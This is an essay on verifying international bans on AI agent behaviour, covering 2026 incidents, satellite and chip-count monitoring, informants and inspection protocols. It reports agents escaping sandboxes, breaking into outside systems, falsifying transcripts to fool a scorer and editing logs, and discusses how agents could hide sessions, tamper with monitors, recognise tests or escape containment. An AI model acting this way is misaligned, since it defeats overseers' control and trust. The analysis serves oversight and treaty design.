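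If OpenAI had said nothing, the Australians might never have found out. Their server presumably held some trace of the agent's visit, but nobody had recognized it as a breach, let alone as the work of an AI system. Hugging Face is a technology company with monitoring designed to detect attacks, whereas the Medicare site publishes spending statistics. An external signal is of little use to a state that isn't monitoring the server where it appears.

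### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. The models included Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

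Jose and Thomas list Google and Meta alongside Anthropic as companies that have disclosed agents accessing external systems. Meta's case dates from August. Google's involved Gemini and dates from May, and Google confirmed it in September, after press reports. Journalists can publish before a company is ready to disclose an incident, and the company then has to confirm or deny it.

Another OpenAI case began during in-house work. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described the case on 20 July, a day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face. A pre-release model had left its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI paused the model. Anyone on the internet could have read the post, but millions of people and authorized AI agents post to GitHub, and a reader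 has no obvious way to tell that an agent lacked permission. OpenAI could tell because it knew what it had allowed the model to do.

### 122 runs with full records

The UK AI Security Institute has better data on how often agents overstep. It had full records of 122 monitored runs and found 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of them, or about 8% of runs. If those runs are typical of the institute's tests, the true share is probably between 5% and 14%.

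Outsiders can't calculate such a rate from the company cases. Anthropic disclosed breaches at three organizations, but outsiders can't tell how often its models misbehave without knowing how many runs it examined. The institute could calculate a rate because it also had the records of the 112 runs where nothing went wrong. Verifying a ban with a threshold, such as the Beijing statement's ban on "consistently" misleading regulators, would require this sort of count. A rival that depends on leaks and victims' reports would learn of some violations but not the total.

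The table sets out all the cases. "Public" means the date on which the public first heard of the act.

| Case | Date of the act | Setting | Who noticed first | Public | Who established the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hacking test | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI named on 21 July | OpenAI, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | Internal evaluation | OpenAI, in mid-August | 24 September | OpenAI |
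| Anthropic models at three organizations | From April | Misconfigured evaluations | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Google, confirming press reports |
| Meta's model | August | Unclear | Unclear | By 24 September | Meta |
| OpenAI model posting to GitHub | Before 20 July | In-house use | Apparently OpenAI | 20 July | OpenAI |
| Agents in the UK institute's 122 runs | By August | Monitored tests | The institute | By late August | The institute |

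### Where the signals came from

All six company cases involved an outside system. Acts that agents committed only inside OpenAI, such as using the early message boards and falsifying transcripts, became public because the break-in at Hugging Face led to an investigation. Without the break-in, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish them. Going by the British figures, unsanctioned acts are not rare, so few purely internal cases are known probably because outsiders could not see them.

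The 2026 cases partly confirm the premise that an operator can stay silent. OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach although the victim had not noticed it, but OpenAI was then reviewing its past activity because of a recent public scandal. Every company case became public on or after 16 July, the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, though some of the acts took place in April and May. Companies appear to have found or admitted more after one victim spoke up.

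Outsiders can tell an intrusion from permitted conduct, because permission to enter a computer comes from its owner. Hugging Face knew that it had not let anyone into its internal systems, so it could identify the break-in as a breach without asking the operator. Permission for an AI system to copy itself comes from the operator, so a victim can't tell whether the copying was allowed. The cases therefore support some hope of checking a ban on agents breaking into other people's systems, but much less hope of checking bans on replication or deception, unless the forbidden act reaches somebody else's network.

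Even for intrusions, the victim may be unable to say who is responsible. *Attribution* means establishing which system caused an act, who ran it, and on whose orders. Hugging Face had a lead in the server name but could not answer the first two questions until OpenAI helped, and the third was harder still. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's files, which showed that the agents' instructions allowed only one intended method on each exercise. This is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack.

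Schneier asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, and predicts an international crisis. The victim state would see an intrusion from a rival's network and have to decide whether it was an accident, a company's negligence or an operation by the rival's intelligence service. Only an accident would breach a behavior ban and nothing else. An operation ordered by a person might also break a use ban or be ordinary espionage. The rival's government could say, possibly through the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September, that its AI agents had acted on their own, but the victim would have no transcripts to check that claim against.

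In all six company cases, the developer confirmed the cause, and outsiders never established it on their own. Outsiders supplied the first lead in the Hugging Face case, and press reports preceded Google's confirmation. A state with skilled investigators might be better than a software company at tracing an intrusion without the developer's help. These cases don't test that, because the developers came forward before anyone had to trace an intrusion without them.

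### What the sample leaves out

None of these cases is known to come from a classified network. The companies that disclosed them had to answer to customers, journalists and regulators, and most of the victims were organizations that could complain publicly. An intelligence agency whose agent got into a foreign server might consider the access a success, and would be legally required to keep it secret either way. If the agent stayed on an isolated network, there would be no outside victim to complain.

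The list also contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. The Medicare breach, for example, would have been missing until OpenAI went back through old runs. Nobody outside the companies knows how thoroughly they have searched, and a company that searches less will have fewer incidents to disclose. A rival should therefore be careful about taking a short list as a sign of good behavior.

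Several of the cases come from tests, where developers often remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe. That may well be true, and if so, these cases overstate the risk from ordinary use. But an operator running its own model can also remove safeguards for real work, and armed forces have asked suppliers for models with fewer of them.

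The agents of 2026 also made little effort to hide from people. They did falsify transcripts, but to fool a scoring program. They left logs on outside machines, used accounts that investigators could trace, and posted on a board that anyone with access to the server could copy. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More careful agents would leave less evidence for victims and operators to find.

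## What a state can learn without permission: satellites, chip counts and informants

In the incidents of 2026, the public learned what an AI agent had done only when a victim, a journalist or a company revealed it. A rival government can investigate for itself by photographing data centers from orbit, counting its opponent's chips, recruiting employees as informants and breaking into networks. If these methods work well enough, an operator can't hide a violation by staying silent, and the fourth premise of the argument against behavior bans fails.

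Arms control treaties use the term *national technical means* for the satellites, sensors and other collection tools that a state uses without the other side's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorized these tools and forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. Those treaties mostly limited things a satellite could photograph, such as missile silos and submarines. To check a ban on AI behavior, a rival would have to find the places where AI systems run and then learn what the systems did there.

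### Data centers seen from above

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a large one needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors where satellites can photograph it. Analysts often give the size of a site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how a site's size affects the chance of finding it. A building of about 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the chips need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment.

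| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size from above, but many industrial sites in electricity records |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

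Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which is the evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts.

Electricity records can help reveal a data center because its demand is high and hardly drops at night, unlike an office's. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock, so the records alone don't identify an AI site. A rival can collect satellite images without anyone's cooperation, but to get these records it would need help from the other country's utilities or a spy inside one.

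Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study. Intelligence agencies may do better, though outsiders can't tell by how much. The figure also assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be hard to hide.

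### Counting chips

A rival can also try to trace advanced AI chips by estimating how many exist and comparing the total with what known buyers own. This is possible because production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the company that owns them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest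 secret cluster, but a high one, at ten times the size of the cluster they consider difficult to conceal.

A state can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch identified sites that hold roughly 3 million chips, about 15% of the world's total. It could name the owners of at least 12 million more but had not identified the buildings that hold them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a government that tried harder would surely find more.

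If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach them afterward. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

Chip counts are most useful for verifying a treaty that limits computing power, since a state would need extra chips to break it. A ban on AI behavior can be broken without extra chips. For example, an agent can copy itself on chips that its operator bought openly and reported to everyone, and the count would still be correct.

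### A search under the sea

Satellite photography is least useful for finding data centers under water. Companies have already put small ones on the seabed, where the water cools them, and Highlander runs some commercially off the Chinese island of Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could train a frontier model in an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice.

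They judged each way of detecting such a site separately:

- **Heat.** Outside shallow, calm water, the site would probably not warm the surface enough for a satellite to distinguish it from natural variation.
- **Sound.** Electrical transformers hum, and a listening buoy might pick this up from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. That usually means placing the buoy inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at similar frequencies, so the sound would not identify a data center.
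- **Construction.** This is the most visible stage. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables such a site would need. Monitors can follow these ships, as well as the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels.
- **Maintenance.** Large training runs often need hands-on repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Regular visits by ships would attract attention.

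No single method is enough, but Teague and colleagues conclude that combining them would make evasion substantially harder, because the methods make up for each other's weaknesses. They think evasion would be much harder on the seabed than on land, but they still advise intelligence agencies to watch the seabed.

This is encouraging for a treaty on large-scale training. Monitors would miss the construction of a site finished before the treaty, but Teague and colleagues think its maintenance would probably still reveal it. However, none of the methods detects what the chips are computing. A rival could pick up a transformer with a hydrophone, and even confirm a data center with a sonar image, without learning anything about what any agent inside had done.

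### What a known site says about conduct

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, describes a "large leap" between locating a data center and determining how it is used. Measurements such as power draw may narrow that gap by revealing whether a site is training a model or running a finished one, which engineers call inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, and for a frontier model it keeps thousands of chips working together for months.

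*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above a certain scale and let countries keep running existing models under supervision. Scher and colleagues write that power draw, heat and network traffic, measured at a data center's perimeter, provide some clues about what happens inside. But they consider it much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. Their treaty relies on this difference, whereas a ban on AI behavior requires the harder check.

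Power readings would reveal little about unapproved copying. Suppose an agent at a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents starts forty sessions of itself without permission, each occupying a whole chip. The sessions would use about 40 kilowatts of the site's 10 megawatts, or 0.4%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. Even a perfect meter would show the same 40 kilowatts if an engineer had ordered the sessions. Power readings would also reveal little about deception, because a false report to a supervisor uses about as much electricity as a true one. Baker and colleagues likewise find such readings too coarse to check rules against specific types of deployment.

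A copy that left the site would be no easier to find from orbit, because running a model takes relatively few chips. Scher makes a related point about the small experiments that produce new AI methods. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and he knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. The satellite limit is more than a thousand times higher. The owner of a rented server would be more likely to notice an escaped copy than anyone watching by satellite.

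A rival might instead watch for effects, such as a sudden improvement in another country's software, science or weapons. Baker and colleagues warn that these effects could be delayed if an operator uses the system only internally, for instance to speed up AI research. Even when effects appear, outsiders may struggle to tell whether ordinary work, permitted AI or forbidden AI caused them. Unapproved copies of an agent might also do the same work as approved ones, with identical results.

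### Employees as witnesses

People inside a program can describe activity that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work as ways to learn from them. The main advantage of these methods is that states can start using them without inventing anything, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are.

Scher examined 28 ways to verify a ban on certain AI research and concluded that secret data centers would be the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He expects the search to be harder than past searches for secret weapons programs, because data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave a noticeable physical trace. But he estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the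 frontier, so an intelligence agency would know whom to watch. Agencies can learn something even when such people stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

Informants can expose a covert project more easily than a single forbidden act, because a project occupies many people for a long time. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Any of them might talk. But only some of OpenAI's staff knew in late June 2026 that its agents were using an unsanctioned message board, and a foreign agency would have had to recruit one of them. If an agent successfully deceives its overseers, none of the staff know what it did,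 so the agency has no informant to recruit.

Automation will probably reduce the number of witnesses further. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. This might work for a ban on large training runs, but to verify a ban on deceiving overseers, a rival would have to rely on reports from the kind of system it suspects of lying.

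Interviews have precedents too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Formal interviews need the host government's consent, but a rival state can talk informally to researchers who have emigrated or travel to conferences. Interviewers look for accounts that don't match. The CIA and the National Security Agency also give their own staff polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

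### What a witness risks

Reporting on an AI system is much riskier for a witness who tells a foreign government than for one who tells their own. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI companies who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal officials, but not those who report it to a foreign government. An employee who gave that government trade secrets along with the report could face up to 15 years in prison under US economic espionage law.

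Reporting a violation in a classified program can itself be a crime. American employees may take complaints to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but giving national defense information to a foreign government is punishable by up to life in prison and, in some cases, death. China also imposes long prison terms for passing state secrets abroad, and its courts can impose death in the gravest cases. A witness may therefore have to leave the country before reporting, and leave relatives behind.

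*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes protections for informants such as guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. A later paper by Scher proposes extending asylum to informants' families and paying informants. The payments are modeled on the whistleblower program of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

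These measures could persuade an engineer at a company to report a violation, but they would do less to persuade an intelligence officer unless governments also changed their secrecy laws to let staff report treaty violations to an international body. Agencies would resist, because an officer who reports unapproved copies of an AI agent also knows which foreign networks the agent was searching. A legal channel would have to let officers report the violation without revealing the target.

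In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, made the best-known recent disclosure from a classified program when he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. The United States charged him with espionage offenses, and he has lived in Russia since. Because he brought documents, readers could learn what the agency's programs collected without relying on his memory. An informant reporting on an AI system would need to bring logs for the same reason, but copying logs from a secret network is harder and more dangerous than describing them.

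### Stealing the records

A rival could also break into the operator's network and read the logs. This comes closer to direct evidence of conduct than any other method that needs no cooperation. Someone with full access could see the commands an agent issued, the instructions it received and its chain of thought, which is enough in many cases to tell unapproved copying from approved copying.

That access is hardest to get on classified networks with no outside connection, which are the ones a rival would most want to see. The logs may also be wrong, as some of the transcripts from OpenAI's July tests were. An intruder who copied part of a database would have less material to compare than the invited investigators had.

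The rival would then have to decide how to use the evidence. If it published the logs, the operator would learn which of its systems had been penetrated and could claim the logs were forged. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence harder to check, so smaller states would largely have to trust a stronger state's account. Intelligence can still prompt a formal inquiry, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

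A treaty is unlikely to make it easier for a state to read a foreign AI company's logs. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree not to interfere with each other's satellites because satellites take pictures from a distance. A foreign agency that can read an AI company's logs may also be able to steal its models' weights, and no government would promise to leave that access in place.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

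The Soviet biological weapons program is a clear example of a treaty violation that stayed secret until an insider revealed it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it gave nobody the right to inspect. A member that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

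Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American satellites photographed suspicious sites, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines.

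Western governments also had evidence that satellites could not provide. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders knew that people had died of anthrax but couldn't establish the cause of the outbreak, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

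In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, contacted the British embassy during a trip to Paris and defected. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was largely a cover for weapons work and that the program was far larger than Western agencies had believed. It included work on antibiotic-resistant plague.

Pasechnik convinced the British and American governments that a program existed, and told them which institutes and people to ask about. His account proved less to everyone else because it was one man's word. He knew his own institute well and other parts of Biopreparat less directly, and he could say little about the laboratories the military ran itself. He also could not establish how much the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew.

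Confirmation came more than two years after Pasechnik defected. The American and British ambassadors confronted Moscow in May 1990, and Soviet officials denied everything. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's former institute. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, and at a site in Siberia a laboratory worker mentioned work on smallpox, which more senior staff then denied. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in early 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and almost 17 years after the treaty took effect.

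Yeltsin also said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of where the victims had been on the likely day of the release. Most had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory. But foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, and the United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive program, which Russia denies.

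Informants can also mislead the governments that trust them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Investigators found none after the invasion, and he later admitted inventing the story. Both he and Pasechnik were insiders describing a hidden weapons program, and outsiders needed access to the country to learn which of them had told the truth.

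An informant like Pasechnik in an AI program could reveal that an agency had built a secret data center, or that its leaders knew their AI agents were making unapproved copies and decided to hide it. He would be much less useful as a source on the copying itself, which might take a few minutes and have no human witness. The Soviet program had buildings and budgets, and thousands of people carried out its orders for years, so the evidence was still there when the visitors arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after its predecessor took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If an AI violation took two years to confirm, the operator might have retired the model and deleted its logs long before then.

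## Inspection and monitoring by agreement

The British and American visitors who toured Biopreparat in 1991 had Moscow's permission. Visitors checking a ban on AI behavior would also need a record of the act, made at the time by something other than the operator. Governments could agree in advance to install instruments that make such records. The operator's side would then no longer hold all the direct evidence, which would challenge the third premise of the argument against behavior bans.

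Nobody has built a system for inspecting and monitoring AI by agreement. The most detailed public plan comes from Baker and colleagues, a RAND-led group. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but only after substantial progress on equipment, most of which doesn't exist yet.

### Declared and undeclared work

Under the plan, each operator confidentially reports, or declares, which large computing clusters it owns and what it runs on them. The rival, or an international body acting for both sides, then has to establish four things:

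- The operator really did the declared work, as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- The operator has no large clusters that it didn't declare.

If all four are true, the operator can't have broken the rules on a large scale. A cheating operator would look for the check that is easiest to evade, so the system is only as reliable as that check. Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from the one the IAEA uses.

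They describe six largely independent ways to carry out the checks, which they call layers. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle do all four jobs, and using several would give protection if one failed. Three layers depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence), and a rival can use these to some extent without permission. The other three depend on hardware at the operator's site (security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors beside the chips).

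The rules can cover anything measurable about an AI system's weights, code and data, which includes the system's inputs and outputs in use. They can therefore include a ban on behavior if inspectors can recognize a breach from those records.

### Chips, cables and power meters

| Method | What it records | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip records | Which code, model and data a chip used, in a certificate that the chip signs | Chips secure enough to resist a state that owns them, and a way to spot disguised models and data |
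| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between servers, or ideally between individual chips | Proven taps, and a method for working out from the samples what software ran |
| External sensors | The chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions | Purpose-built sensors and enclosures, and a reliable way to convert readings into amounts of work |

On-chip records would give the clearest view, and some of the technology is already on sale. Confidential computing, for example, lets a chip run an approved program on data that the program's owner can't read. The UK AI Security Institute has used a version of it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing technologies in 2024. In an arms control setting, the operator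 could also take the chips apart, perhaps with help from the company that designed them. Baker and colleagues estimate that if existing chips proved insufficiently secure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors are separate devices, so both sides can examine them and fit them to chips already in use. But data moves between neighboring chips at around a terabyte per second, over proprietary connections that are very hard to tap. Between servers it moves at around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to sample the traffic even there. A tap between servers would also miss work done within a single server. If the operator encrypted its traffic and didn't share the key, a tap would collect only scrambled data.

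Sensors can show that a chip is busy but not exactly how much work it has done. Depending on the task and the software, a chip may do from less than 1% to about 90% of the calculations it is theoretically capable of. Inspectors would have to estimate how fast an efficient operator could have done the declared work, and ask about any chips that seemed to take too long.

Governments might be able to start before all of this is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection of data centers can often substitute for missing technology. They also describe a secure processor that would attach to each AI chip and save snapshots of the chip's memory. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

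### One month at a data center

Suppose a treaty covers a company's data center with 10,000 AI chips, and the other party to the treaty is a rival state. An inspection for one month might go like this:

1. Technicians from both sides check the building and install the taps. Each side takes a few randomly chosen taps apart, the rival to confirm that they record honestly and the operator to confirm that they don't spy. The taps have no internet connection.
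2. The operator declares which model it runs and lists the month's 10 million sessions. It keeps the model and the session records, but as it goes along it gives the rival a *cryptographic commitment* for each file. This is a short string of characters calculated from the file, which doesn't reveal the contents. If anyone later changes the file, the string no longer matches.
3. The taps sample the traffic throughout the month and make commitments to what they recorded.
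4. The inspectors pick 1,000 sessions at random. The operator loads the model and the records of those sessions onto a separate cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster checks the files against the commitments, re-runs the sessions and compares the results with the records and the tap samples.
5. The inspectors add up the declared work. In a month of 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared sessions account for 95% of them.
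6. The cluster runs agreed tests on the model and on the session records, and reports only whether each test passed.

Each side controls the part of the jointly secured cluster that it worries about most. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the rival supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The operator guards the building, searches people as they leave and controls every cable, so it knows how much information gets out. The operator might also have to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

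An operator could try to cheat when the cluster re-runs its work. The operator's software might replay stored answers without running the model, or use a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Inspectors could examine the code and check that the intermediate calculations also match. Researchers have tested only a few of these defenses, mainly for training. Honest operators might also fail the check, because identical chips can give slightly different results on the same task. Baker and colleagues think operators could prevent this with little overhead when running a finished model.

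The commitments would remove one of the operator's main advantages, the ability to alter records undetected. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, investigators had to work with a copy of a message board that the agents had gained the power to edit. With commitments, an operator that deleted or altered a file could not produce the version it had committed to. The treaty could make that a violation, whatever the file contained. Nuclear inspectors similarly presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding something.

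### Unapproved copies inside the site

Suppose that during the month an agent starts forty sessions of itself without permission, and the operator's software lists them with the rest. Re-running them on the cluster would confirm that the model produced the recorded outputs, but it would not show whether anyone had approved the sessions. The agreed tests would therefore have to check the session records for approval.

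This would be much easier if the treaty required a person to enter a key for every copy. The cluster could then check all 10 million sessions for valid keys without re-running them or reading their contents. The commitments would prevent the operator from adding a missing key afterward. The operator could still give the keys to software that approves everything, so inspectors would need to interview the people who were supposed to hold them.

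If the forty sessions are missing from the list, either because the agent hid them or because the operator left them out, the inspectors can't pick them for re-running. They could look at the unexplained 5% of chip-hours, but that equals 500 chips running all month, and forty sessions using one chip each would account for at most 8% of it.

Taps have a better chance of catching hidden sessions because they sample all traffic, declared or not. If a tap recorded one message in 10,000 and the hidden sessions sent a million messages between servers, it would record about a hundred of them. Inspectors would then have to work out that these belonged to no declared session. Baker and colleagues list this kind of analysis as an unsolved problem.

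### Copies that leave

A copy of a model that leaves the site is easier to catch than one that stays, because its weights have to cross the site's boundary, which has far fewer cables than the inside. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights in the data center and monitoring the data center closely, so that inspectors know where all the copies are.

Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The chips could exchange data freely with each other, but their connection to everything else would be fast enough for text and too slow for helping to train a model across several sites. They intend this as a check on secret training, but it would also slow an escape. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the connection carried one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, even if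 the connection carried nothing else.

Operators could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could use them. Baker and colleagues think on-chip records and network taps might make such containment verifiable even when someone runs only a few copies of a model. Most of their plan works only on a large scale, so this exception makes a ban on copies leaving declared sites the most promising version of a replication ban.

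An agent could still get around it. If its developer sells access to the same model, the agent could rent a server and have it send requests to the commercial service. Only text would cross the site's boundary, but a new agent running on the same model would be working outside.

Verification plans mostly assume that any cheating would come from the operator. With a replication ban, the AI system might also tamper with the instruments, as OpenAI's agents did with one of the company's internal servers. Taps that record passively and accept no commands from the network would be harder for an agent to reach, and engineers would have to test them against agents as well as human hackers.

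### What inspectors could learn about deception

To check whether a model deceives its overseers, inspectors could use the jointly secured cluster to stage situations in which the model would gain by lying. The results would show how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from its behavior in ordinary use. Models increasingly recognize tests, and a sealed cluster running an inspector's questions may look quite unlike ordinary work.

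The inspectors would also have to decide whether to show the operator the questions in advance. An operator that saw them could train the model to pass, while one that didn't might fear that they were designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the cluster could prevent the questions from accessing the weights directly and release only a few characters of results.

The session records are more useful than staged tests because the model produced them in ordinary work, before anyone knew which sessions the inspectors would choose. A program could look for reports that contradict the record, such as an agent telling its supervisor that it ran a set of checks when the log contains no such command. A tap might also expose falsified logs like those OpenAI's agents produced in July, because a separate device could have kept a sample of what the agents sent over the network.

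This catches only lies that contradict another record. If a model deliberately does badly on a task, its log is consistent, and the result looks like an honest mistake. Catching subtler lies would require someone to read and judge the sessions, and 10 million are too many for people. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors, whose memory inspectors could wipe afterward, but they don't know when such auditors will be good enough. Each side would also worry that an auditor supplied by the other had hidden instructions.

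### Thousands of chips and forty sessions

The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that scale partly to avoid intruding on small users and partly because their methods rely on samples and estimates, which can't distinguish a small violation from noise. In their example, verifying a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data is feasible, but verifying a rule about all of it may not be, because breaking that rule could take very little computing.

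A ban on any unapproved copying has the same problem. Suppose the operator lists the forty sessions but falsifies their records, and the inspectors can detect this only by re-running them. A random sample of 1,000 from the month's 10 million sessions has about a 0.4% chance of including at least one of the forty. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to re-run about 720,000 sessions, or 7% of the total.

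A threshold would improve the odds considerably. If the treaty allowed no more than one unapproved session in a thousand, and the true rate was just above that, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved session. Inspectors would need a somewhat larger sample to show that the rate exceeded the limit. A rival with no access would find a rate harder to observe than a single act, but random access to complete records would make the rate easier to observe.

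Governments might not accept a threshold if they think a single escaped copy could do serious harm. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that frontier systems may be dangerous even without running on a large scale.

### A more hopeful estimate

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They rate whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centers, they answer "No" for today and "Yes" for five years on.

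They reach this conclusion even under deliberately difficult assumptions, namely that operators will be able to train large models across many small data centers, that better methods will keep reducing the computing power required, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. Their plan resembles the inspection described above. Chips or network devices produce commitments about the data involved, and a neutral data center, which both sides build and secure, checks the real data against the rules without showing it to either side.

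One version uses confidential computing features that leading chips already have. The other puts new devices in the network and makes commitments to all traffic, so there would be no unsampled traffic in which to hide a small job. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, compared with several years for new features inside chips. They add that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network version would be on a large scale.

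Harack and colleagues' "Yes" covers rules about computations. They exclude agreements about intentions because no evidence could verify them, even in theory. A ban on starting sessions without approval falls within the "Yes", because starting a session is a computation and the treaty can define approval as a key. Deception depends partly on whether a false statement was deliberate, so a verifiable ban would have to prohibit something more observable, such as reports that contradict the log. Harack and colleagues add that researchers have barely studied how to verify AI agents and systems that use outside tools, which are the systems most likely to copy themselves.

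They are less hopeful about small models. Once a large model is publicly available to download, others can modify it and run it on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. A treaty that exempted weaker chips would be easier to carry out but would not cover this work.

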